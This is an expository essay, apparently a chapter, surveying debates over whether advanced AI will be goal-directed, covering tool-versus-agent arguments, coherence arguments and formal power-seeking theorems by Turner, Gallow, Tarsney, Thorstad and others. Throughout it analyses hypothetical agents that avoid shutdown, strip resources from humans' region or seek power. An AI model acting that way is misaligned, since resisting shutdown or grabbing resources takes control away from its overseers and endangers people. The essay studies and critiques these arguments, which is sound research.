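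This objection applies to a tool that chooses its words by their effect on the reader. Karnofsky, replying in the comments, proposed displaying plans with a fixed routine that had no utility function. Programmers could compute AIXI's best policy, print it, question the program about the policy's consequences, and carry it out only if it looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's model of the world is a weighted sum over a huge set of programs, and nobody would know what any of them represented. AIXI also scores only its own inputs, so its users couldn't ask it for a plan about anything else. The fixed routine removes the incentive to mislead people, but they still need to understand what it prints.

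Yudkowsky had a stronger case about what people would build. Software that reallocates memory, stabilizes a car or trades shares in microseconds acts without human approval, because waiting for a person would take too long. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that agents should also learn better, since they can choose what to try next.

Karnofsky had written that people should by default picture advanced AI as a tool. Companies have since turned language models into agents, including coding models that run commands, edit files and search a disk without a person approving each step. The same models can still suggest a change and leave a programmer to make it. The spread of agents is therefore strong evidence about what people want from AI, but much weaker evidence that intelligence requires agency.

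### A pool of services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the case for non-agents furthest. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text, proposing a design or criticizing one. Developing new AI systems is one of these services, so the systems as a group can improve quickly even if none of them rewrites itself or has improvement as a goal. Drexler counts agents as one kind of product that these services might supply.

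A translation service, for example, is a fixed function that takes in one text and returns another. It might use superhuman knowledge of the world, and more knowledge would improve its translations. But its task ends when the text is finished, so it has no use for resources after that. Drexler draws support from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have small, short-lived goals.

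Drexler also observed that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are easy to satisfy. A system satisfies them if it never acts or if it values all outcomes equally. Any system that acts only once also satisfies them, because it makes no second choice that could conflict with the first.

A group of maximizers also doesn't have to behave like a single maximizer. Suppose three services rank three designs, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a group that decided by majority vote would have circular preferences. Drexler regards rivalry among the services as useful, because a client can ask one service to look for faults in another's proposal.

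Some of Drexler's expectations have held up badly. He argued that optimizing a system for one task would remove its other abilities, so that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Developers instead found it worthwhile to train single language models that translate, program and plan. He was more careful about the risks, and warned that combinations of services could form agents, deliberately or by accident. His model establishes that very capable AI could take a form other than a unified agent, but not that competition will favor that form.

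### The argument from consistency

Many people who expected goal-directed AI anyway relied on the idea that inconsistent choices are wasteful. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the fullest popular statement of this idea. He calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy does strictly better by the agent's own standards. The simplest of his examples is paying to go around a circle of preferences.

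One example concerns a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Suppose he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. No single price per life fits both decisions. Buying the dialysis machine instead would save two more lives and leave him $900,000. If no rearrangement of his spending could save more lives, an observer can describe him as paying a consistent price for a life, even if he has never thought of one himself, apart from complications with options too large for the budget.

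Another case, based on an experiment called the Allais paradox, involves chance. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If $0 has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1, the first choice requires the utility of $5 million to be below 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the second requires it to be above 0.5/0.45, which is the same number.

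Yudkowsky shows how this can lose a player money. A switch starts at A, and a coin will be tossed. On heads the player gets nothing. On tails the player gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90 percent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A offers a 50 percent chance of $1 million and B a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have been better whichever way the coin fell. The loss also depends on a lack of foresight, since a player who foresaw the second payment could refuse to make the first.

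Yudkowsky says in a footnote that none of these demonstrations is a coherence theorem. They are informal reasons to think such theorems ought to exist, and he refers readers to harder results, such as one by the statistician Abraham Wald. Put together with the conclusion that many readers drew, the argument runs as follows:

1. Unless an agent's choices can be described as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
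2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies, or at least none that people could notice.
3. So people will be able to describe a sufficiently advanced AI as maximizing expected utility.
4. An agent that fits this description is goal-directed, meaning that it steers toward certain outcomes across many situations.
5. So a sufficiently advanced AI will be goal-directed, with the usual reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

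*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) sets out the first three lines in much this form to reject the first. It argues that no theorem supports that line, because an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid such losses. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at Berkeley, had argued against the fourth line in 2018. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't contain the fourth line, and he states repeatedly that the reasoning cannot determine what anyone should want.

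### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah imagined a robot that only twitches, perhaps because its motors are wired to a random number generator. Intuitively, the robot has no goal. It makes no plans, is not trying to twitch as much as possible, and would do nothing to stop someone from switching it off.

Now define a utility function over complete histories, meaning everything that has happened so far together with the robot's next action. After a history h, let

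U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action the robot takes after h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

Over 1,000 steps the robot scores 1,000, the highest possible total, and any other behavior would score less. The twitching robot therefore maximizes U perfectly, and the same construction works for a thermostat, a rock or a person.

The recipe needs a small change if the robot's actions affect how long the run lasts. Suppose the robot's program has it walk off a ledge at step 3, which ends the run with a score of 3. Stepping back would lose one point, but following the program from then on could earn seven more by step 10, for a total of 9. If the recipe instead awards zero at every step after the first departure from the program, walking off the ledge maximizes utility again.

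With utility functions this permissive, nobody can prove from an agent's behavior that its preferences are circular. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler has spent money to end up back at the starting point, but the airline has not run a money pump, because the traveler wanted the trip. Similarly, an agent that keeps driving between Memphis, New York and Chicago might want to make the drive.

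The third line of the argument is therefore true of every possible system, so it can't support the fourth, which is true only of some. Knowing that an AI maximizes the expected value of some utility function over histories doesn't help us predict what it will do. Karnofsky had made the same observation in passing in 2012, when he remarked that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps "as to any set of actions".

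Shah also argued that if advanced AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in a world without chance, where it can predict everything exactly. In such a world, most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have nothing to apply to, and the rest essentially require only that the AI's preferences don't go in circles. It would be very strange if that alone implied that an AI would seize power.

The same point affects warnings that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. If a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the harm from that error is only a sore toe. The warnings are about errors in broad goals, such as leaving the family dog out of a household robot's reward, and they apply only if the system has such a goal.

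Shah left open the possibility that AI would be harmful. He thought people might well build goal-directed systems, partly because such systems are useful, and he later came to think that reinforcement learning would probably produce them. He argued that any case for expecting AI to have goals must be based on facts like these about how people build it, because the mathematics does not show that it will have them.

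### What utility may depend on

The theorem is more informative when there is a limit on what the utility function can take into account. Most of the examples in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* assume such a limit. The administrator cares only about lives, and a trader of apples and oranges always wants more of each fruit. Yudkowsky says the reasoning begins only after the agent has stated what it prefers.

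The dirt-dumping cleaner shows the effect of different limits. Suppose it stays on one square and alternates forever between sucking up dirt and dumping it back, though it could do nothing instead. Suppose also that utility is the sum of the scores for the situation after each step. The table shows whether some utility function of each type fits the cleaner's behavior, and whether one fits a robot that twitches on a dirty floor without changing it.

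| What the utility function may depend on | Twitching robot | Suck-and-dump cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history, including actions | Yes | Yes |
| The state of the floor | Yes | Yes, if it is indifferent to dirt |
| The state of the floor, with indifference ruled out | Yes, if it prefers dirt | No |
| The state of the floor and the battery charge, with more charge always better | No | No |

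In the third row, a cleaner that preferred a clean floor would stop after sucking, and one that preferred dirt would never suck. In the last row, both machines could save charge by staying still in whichever condition they preferred. The theorem now rules out some behavior, but each step down the table adds an assumption about what the machine cares about. Whoever applies the theorem has to know that the floor and the battery matter to the machine and that its motion doesn't.

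Shah doubted that such an assumption is safe for an unknown AI. People care about more than the state of the world at a given moment. They also care whether someone kept a promise or obtained consent, which depends on what happened earlier. A modeler can account for this by including a record of the past in the state, but a complete record restores the freedom the limit was meant to remove.

In many settings the assumptions are easy to justify. A bacterium needs food, and a company that trains an AI to make money will favor versions that don't waste money. An observer who knows which resources a system needs can make meaningful predictions by assuming that it won't waste them. Those predictions depend on knowledge of the particular system, but the abstract argument was supposed to work without such knowledge.

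Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examined the dispute in more detail and found Shah broadly correct, but the issue more complicated than Shah had presented it. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions that the post relied on, but still agreed with its general direction.

### Telling agents from devices

Ronny Fernandez's reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes another way to restore content to the claim that a system is a maximizer, which is to ask how useful that description is. Fernandez accepts that the twitching robot maximizes Shah's function, but points out that nobody could use the function to predict the robot, because writing it down requires already knowing every twitch.

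Fernandez therefore calls a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximizer. "Best" can mean quickest. Most people would predict a chess program's next move by looking for a good move, since tracing the code by hand would take far too long. "Best" can also mean shortest. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot just as well as one that models the world, compares possible futures and selects twitching, and it is shorter.

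In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues published a formal test along similar lines in *Agents and Devices*. They described a device by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by the function it optimizes. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is one or the other from its behavior alone. They demonstrated the method on the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

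A simplified calculation shows how such a test can work. Suppose an object can move in four directions on a grid of 25 squares with walls. Listing its move from every square takes 2 bits per square, or 50 bits. Suppose also that a general description of a route planner takes 20 bits and naming the goal square takes about 5 more, so the agent description takes about 25 bits. If both descriptions fit every move, and each extra bit halves a description's initial weight, as in AIXI, the agent description is about 34 million times as probable as the list. The result is reversed for the robot that always twitches. Its rule takes a few bits, and the planner adds 20 bits without improving any prediction, so the device description is about a million times as probable.

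The reflex cleaner in the two-square world is a device by this test, even though no agent could score higher there. Its whole table takes at most 8 bits, fewer than the planner alone. In a house with hundreds of rooms, a full table would be enormous, and a planner might be the shorter description. The test separates scoring well from being goal-directed, which the theorem can't do.

These proposals have to assume a preference for simple or convenient descriptions. Fernandez's first definition makes goal-directedness depend on the observer. Shah objected that many people's best model of a laptop is that it wants something, yet they need not worry about it taking over the world. The shortest-program version avoids that problem, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. But to apply it, an observer has to know how the system behaves in a wide range of situations. For example,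 a machine that simply twitches and one that tries to maximize its lifetime total of twitches look identical until someone tries to switch them off.

Shah thought simplicity mattered. A system that contains an explicit utility function probably contains a fairly simple one, because a table covering every history would not fit in any computer. Even the two-square world, with four possible percepts, has about 10⁶⁰² percept sequences of 1,000 steps. Shah expected simple, explicitly represented functions to usually produce goal-directed behavior. That conclusion depends on how the system works internally, but the theorem covers only its choices.

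### Pressure toward consistency

Grace, writing for the research project AI Impacts, accepted that the theorem rules out no behavior but argued that it still bears on how advanced AI is likely to behave. Consistency can make some behaviors more likely without making any impossible. And an observer can't show that a system is consistent by inventing preferences that fit its behavior, because consistency depends on what the system actually prefers and believes.

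In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. Some utility function fits these choices, perhaps one that rewards agreeing with sales staff. But if the program favors gym access, better access and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, its own preferences give it a reason to change.

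The program could become more consistent by revising itself, its makers or a selection process could favor more consistent versions, or consistent programs could outcompete wasteful ones. Grace guesses that a reformed program would usually stay close to where it started. One that had been willing to trade ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one would probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It would be unlikely to end up with the goal of making one exact sequence of trades. Because it would no longer undo its own work, it would push harder in the direction it was already going and so become more goal-directed.

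The strength of this pressure is unknown. Grace notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make it worth attention, regard the loss as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its preferences. The second condition resembles Bostrom's point that an agent has little reason to fix beliefs that no bookmaker will ever exploit. Researchers can measure how consistently language models choose, which is a better guide to the size of the effect than the theorem.

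Grace's argument applies only to a system that already has something like preferences. In their exchange, Shah largely agreed that pressure to be consistent might turn such a system's weak goals into strong ones. But he had questioned whether intelligence implies having any goals at all, and this pressure would not affect an intelligent system without them.

Ngo questioned Grace's use of the word "preferences". Her argument needs preferences to be something inside the system, distinct from its behavior, but her tentative definition refers to a tendency to produce actions that favor certain outcomes. If an observer has to infer preferences from behavior, Shah's construction applies again. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character. One can prove theorems about health points, and they have something to do with real health, but an engineer who tried to design an artificial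 liver by maximizing its health points would make little progress. In Ngo's view, researchers lack an account of what goals are in a real mind, and talking about utility obscures this.

Under this comparison, utility can still be useful in some ways. A single health score might help a hospital decide whom to treat first, even though a surgeon couldn't learn anything about livers from it. Utilities can also help predict the choices of a system whose aims are known. Grace's example of two couples in parked cars suggests why something internal must matter as well. One couple is happy to sit still, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a disagreement that could eventually lead them to drive off.

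### Avoiding exploitation

The second line of the argument, that an advanced AI won't pursue dominated strategies, is often stated as the claim that it won't let others exploit it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that this claim doesn't imply that such an AI will act as if it were maximizing expected utility. He thinks, however, that the way the inference fails offers lessons about how to model advanced AI.

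An agent can protect itself from some traps without becoming consistent. Omohundro's traveler prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it also refuses to move to any city it likes less than one it has already left. Starting in Chicago, it pays to drive to New York, which it considers worth the price. It won't continue to Memphis, because it likes Memphis less than Chicago. The traveler keeps all three preferences, but nobody can get it to pay to travel in a circle.

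The same traveler, starting in New York with the same amount of money, would go on to Memphis. Its choice in New York depends on where it has been, so no utility function over cities and money describes its behavior. A utility function over whole histories does, but some function of that kind describes any system. An observer who knew only that the traveler avoids exploitation could not predict where it will stop.

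## What the power-seeking theorems prove, 2015–2026

Under Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, people could predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its final goals, as long as the same means would help with a wide range of goals. But Bostrom did not explain how to measure that range, or how much of it the means must help with. From 2015 onward, researchers proposed exact definitions and proved theorems about them. Critics have mostly accepted the proofs and asked how much they reveal about AI systems people might actually build.

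### Regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled a universe made up of separate regions. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region limit what it can do there, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and always follows a plan with the highest possible total.

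Suppose nothing that happens in one region affects the agent's utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for that region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources the agent puts in and yields extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make. If the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. This also holds for an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

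Their illustration is a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns the bit into a useless X and releases one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Suppose the agent's own region reads 0000 and it gets one point for each 1 there, while people live in another region that reads 0110. If the agent leaves the people alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, and it scores 2. If it gives no weight to the people's region, it burns all four of their bits, flips all four of its own and scores 4.

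Some writers had suggested that a powerful AI would leave humanity alone because space holds far more resources than Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered that the agent can take both. It would spare Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded, or if the agent cared enough about what happened there. In their model, the agent also trades with people only while trade brings in more than taking by force. This result limits Waser's argument for cooperation, much as Fox and Shulman's work had.

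In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) finds this plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he notes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The model gives no reason to expect that designers would assign a low weight to the region where people live. If they assigned it a high weight, resources would flow toward people instead.

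Suppose each 1 in the people's region of the Bit Universe is worth two points to the agent. Its best plan is now to burn three of its own bits and use the energy to make one 1 at home and turn the people's 0110 into 1111. The agent spends most of its resources on their region, but still ruins it if they wanted 0110. Designers therefore have to specify correctly what is good about a region as well as how much the region matters. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume, but do not prove, that human preferences are too complicated for an independently chosen utility function to match.

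### Power as average attainable value

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied options instead of regions. They start with a Markov decision process without rewards, then add a reward function that assigns a number to each state. They use an optimal policy for that reward function to represent a highly intelligent agent.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

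POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- R is a reward function drawn from some probability distribution, and E is the average over that distribution.
- V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward that any policy can collect from state s under R.
- R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already in s and can do nothing about that.
- The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the number would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

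Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in a single state always gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move freely among three states, and stay in any of them, gets the highest of three random rewards, which averages 3/4. With n states, the power is n/(n + 1). This definition of power does not involve money, weapons or control over people.

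But the result depends on the distribution. If the distribution always puts the only reward on the shutdown state, that state has the most power. Turner and colleagues avoided choosing a distribution by considering every way of shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states. They say something holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever function one starts from, at least as many of the shuffled versions strictly favor it as strictly oppose it. They compare this to a vote. "Most" can therefore mean an even split, and it doesn't indicate which reward functions designers are likely to write.

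### A doorway and an off switch

Suppose a cleaner stands in a doorway and must take one of two exits. One leads to a shutdown state it can never leave. The other leads to spot A in a room with three spots, A, B and C. At each step after that, the cleaner can stay where it is or move to either of the other spots. As in Turner and colleagues' model, the cleaner receives the shutdown state's reward again at every step it spends there, just as it would in any other state.

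There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the shutdown state and the three spots. A patient cleaner gives almost all the weight to where it ends up, so it heads for whichever state is worth 4. The shutdown state is worth 4 in 6 of the assignments, and a spot in the room is worth 4 in the other 18. An impatient cleaner gives more weight to its first step, which always leads to either the shutdown state or A.

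| Discount rate γ | Assignments in which it shuts down | Assignments in which it enters the room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 18 |

Entering the room is hardest to justify when the reward is 3 for shutdown, 1 for A and 4 elsewhere. An agent that enters gets 1 for one step and 4 on every step after that, which is better than a steady 3 only if the discount factor γ is above two-thirds.

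The proof of the general result works by swapping rewards. Whenever an assignment makes shutdown the best place to end up, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A produces an assignment that favors the room. Each assignment that favors shutdown gets its own partner, so these assignments can never outnumber those that favor the room. The cleaner's room has three spots to swap with, so the assignments that favor it outnumber the others three to one. Turner and colleagues proved only that the assignments favoring shutdown are not a majority. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the lower bound on the share favoring the alternative to shutdown to three-quarters for one of the original toy environments, and extended the approach to agents that do not maximize.

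With 99 spots in the room, only one assignment in 100 would favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues' own example is the video game Pac-Man, in which being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states within reach. They conclude that most reward functions make it optimal for a patient player to stay alive, though hardly any of those functions resemble the game's actual score.

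Acting optimally can still mean choosing a position with less power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. The second route is better with probability 2/3, because for most reward functions the more powerful position is a detour.

### What the theorems assume

The shutdown result depends on several conditions:

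- The agent follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues note that real learned policies rarely are optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.
- Rewards attach to states, and the agent gives enough weight to the distant future.
- The set of states is finite, and the agent can observe which state it is in and knows what its actions do.
- The options on one side include a copy of those on the other. For shutdown, it is enough that the agent could settle in some other state instead.
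- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be likelier to specify some arrangements than others.

The third condition matters more than it might seem. In one of their examples, a state offers an astronomical number of actions, but only two lead to additional states worth reaching. An optimal agent gains power by going to the state with all these actions. An agent that has to find the two useful actions by trial and error never will, so it can do more from a different state with fewer actions.

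Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems are about keeping options open. They also say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power, in their sense, takes power from others.

### When utility covers whole histories

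The count also depends on what the agent's utility can take into account, and the tendency is stronger when the agent has preferences over sequences of states. Suppose the cleaner makes two moves after it arrives in the room or shuts down. In the room, it can choose among three spots at each move, so there are 9 possible histories. After shutdown, it stays in the same state, so there is only 1. If each of the 10 histories has a different utility and the utilities are shuffled, shutdown is best only one time in 10.

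But a history can also include the agent's actions, as in Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. In Turner and colleagues' mathematics, an agent in a shutdown state can still take any action, and every action leads back to the same state. The cleaner then has 9 histories if it is shut down and 9 if it is not, one for each pair of actions, so shutdown is best half the time and the tendency to avoid it disappears.

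One can object that a switched-off machine takes no actions. That would restore the tendency in this example, but only by adding an assumption about what the agent cares about.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* draws a related distinction between "grand world" decisions, whose possible outcomes always differ according to which choice the agent made, and "small world" decisions, in which two choices could lead to the same outcome. Formal work on convergence has often assumed small worlds. In a grand-world decision, an agent can care about the choice itself. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over Earth's resources, even if doing so would let it calculate more digits later. Gallow proves that in such a decision, for every available act, infinitely many sets of desires make that act the only rational one. Instrumental convergence is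 a claim about what is likely, so this result doesn't refute it, but any prediction has to come from assumptions about which desires are likely.

### Three biases

The philosopher Gallow therefore asked what an agent, whom he calls Sia, would do if her desires were chosen at random. For each possible way the world could be, he draws a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The draws are independent and come from symmetric distributions with the same average. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring her resources or protect her life.

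This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' result because the two answer different questions. In a comparison between only shutdown and a plan of staying at B, the cleaner is also equally likely to prefer either one. The cleaner prefers the room to shutdown three times out of four because the room contains three such plans and only one of them has to be the best. Gallow's analysis of decisions made in several stages finds the same effect, a bias toward choices that allow more choices later.

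Gallow finds two other biases. One is toward preserving one's own desires, as Bostrom had predicted, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a coauthor, denies that instrumental rationality requires this. The other is toward acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, the high and low utilities randomly drawn for those worlds tend to cancel out, so the act's expected utility stays close to the average. An act with one certain outcome tends to have a more extreme expected utility, so it is more often the best of three acts, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia has about a 38 percent chance of choosing the act that leaves least to chance, and 33 and 29 percent chances of choosing the others.

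None of these biases guarantees what Sia will choose. Gallow proves that she has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing any given act when she has three options, and at least 12.5 percent when she has four. The biases can also conflict. A cleverer Sia might have more choices later, but since she can't foresee what she would choose, making herself cleverer also leaves more to chance. If she is highly disruptive, her survival may leave more to chance than her destruction. Gallow concludes that the biases are at best weak support for Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

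The random draw is the obvious target for criticism. When readers of an early draft raised it online, Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural way to spread probabilities over possible desires, partly out of charity to the thesis. He asked how else to interpret the claim that most desires favor seeking power, if his way was wrong. The question is fair, because anyone who says that power would be useful for most goals must be able to say what "most" means.

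### Power as a set of available lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tried to keep what is right about convergence while assuming less about the goals and the environment. In his model, the agent moves through a decision tree, making choices and encountering chance events until it reaches a final outcome. It maximizes expected utility, and its utility function can rank the outcomes in any way. Tarsney allows any probability distribution over utility functions that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utility functions in advance, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

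An agent's power at any point in the tree is the set of lotteries over outcomes it could bring about from there. Tarsney compares these sets in four ways and works out how often a random agent would choose the more powerful of two positions.

| The more powerful position's set of lotteries | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Contains the other set, and more | More than half the time |
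| Extends beyond the other set in every direction | Practically always |
| Contains a copy of the other set with the outcomes relabeled, and more | At least half the time |
| Extends beyond such a copy in every direction | More than half the time |

Survival fits the first row. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available, whatever happens without it. If it survives, it can usually bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can do other things too. Free information also never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore the information.

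Gallow had warned that results like these are easy to get. If power means an ability that an agent gives up nothing to have, then it is useful in the way that free birthday candles are useful. Tarsney replies that his results have consequences when an agent must give something up to gain power. In the second row of the table, any agent with preferences among the outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance at the more powerful position.

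He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict a random agent's choices in this way. Suppose there are 10 possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the other nine with equal probability. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving each of the rest at about 8 percent. An agent that rates one outcome at 0 and the others at 1 expects 1 from the first position and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that rates one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects about 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. The two agents prefer different positions, so neither position offers more power for both.

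Most real choices involve tradeoffs of this kind, so an agent's interest in power often doesn't predict what it will choose. Tarsney's exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It gives any maximizer at least as much expected utility as any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as good. The prospect matters most to an agent with a realistic chance of getting it and little to lose, like the AI with unlimited demands in Shulman's earlier comparison. Tarsney thinks that convergence may predict little in a world with many powerful agents, none of which can hope for anything near absolute power.

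Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to seeking power and might refuse it even when it would serve their other goals. If such agents are possible, no kind of power can attract every agent. But an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so Tarsney suspects that the weaker tendencies would still hold. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

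### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom argues that some means would help with many goals, and that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims and adds a third, that agents are likely to pursue such means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs this third claim.

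Thorstad illustrates the first gap with money. It would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The second gap is about degree. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world, and many would dislike ruling it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point, observing that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may also place some value on the people who live in them.

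The theorems do little to close the second gap. Turner and colleagues' results are about keeping options open, which an agent could do to save whales. Thorstad also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might itself close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closest, because their agent strips a region of whatever it can profitably take. But it does so only if it gives the people there too little weight or values the wrong things about their region. If an agent had Thorstad's scruples, they would be part of its utility function, and maximizing that function would keep it from robbing the bank. The defenders' best answer is that designers may fail to include such scruples, but the danger then depends on a design failure as well as on the usefulness of power.

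### Dreamland

Thorstad tests the counting argument by changing how the environment represents shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can move among freely but never leave. While there, the agent engages only in harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

Suppose the cleaner's doorway leads either to the room with three spots or to a Dreamland with nine states. A patient cleaner again heads for the state with the highest reward. If we shuffle 12 different rewards among the 12 states, the highest lands in Dreamland three times out of four. The same argument that implied the cleaner would avoid shutdown now implies that it will probably enter Dreamland.

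Turner and colleagues could accept this prediction, but then designers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland to the machine's options. Turner and colleagues could instead say that an intelligent agent would see that all nine states are effectively the same and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this second answer more plausible but points out that it gives up the counting argument, because it lets the agent's view of the states override their number.

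A defender can use the second answer to recover part of the argument. If an agent cares only about the world outside its own circuits, all of Dreamland counts as a single outcome, which is whatever happens outside while the agent is there. Staying active gives it many outcomes to choose from, so Dreamland becomes as unattractive as shutdown. This repair seems right for an agent that wants to change the world, but it assumes something about the content of the agent's goals, which the theorem was supposed to avoid.

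### Whether the count predicts anything

Even a correct count might not predict what any particular agent will do, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If designers build a cleaner that assigns a value of 4 to being off and lower values to everything else, it shuts down, no matter how many other assignments would have sent it into the room.

Thorstad considers the reply that such a cleaner is lucky, because it could easily have had different values. He compares the cleaner's values with his own attitude toward an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping comes out best in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four actions, the same fraction as for the cleaner's shutdown state. This doesn't show that Thorstad narrowly escaped becoming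 a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous, because the processes that shaped his values did not pick an arrangement at random.

He expects the same of an intelligent AI with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training. As evidence that language models understand what people mean, he describes telling OpenAI's GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan when asked about it. It is harder to infer how an agent would behave during a long task when nobody is asking such questions.

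Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. On this view, the count matters when designers make errors they cannot foresee. If those errors were scattered at random among the possible arrangements, most would favor staying active.

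Krakovna and Kramar offer the strongest version of this reply in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only goals that fit an agent's behavior in training. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

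Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and it can reach only states it never visited in training. Swapping the rewards of these states produces a new goal that fits the agent's training behavior as well as the old one did. Krakovna and Kramar use the same kind of swap as before, between shutdown and a state the agent can keep revisiting. If n such states are available and the agent is patient enough, it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit. If the cleaner's doorway and room were both new to it, the fraction would be at least three-quarters.

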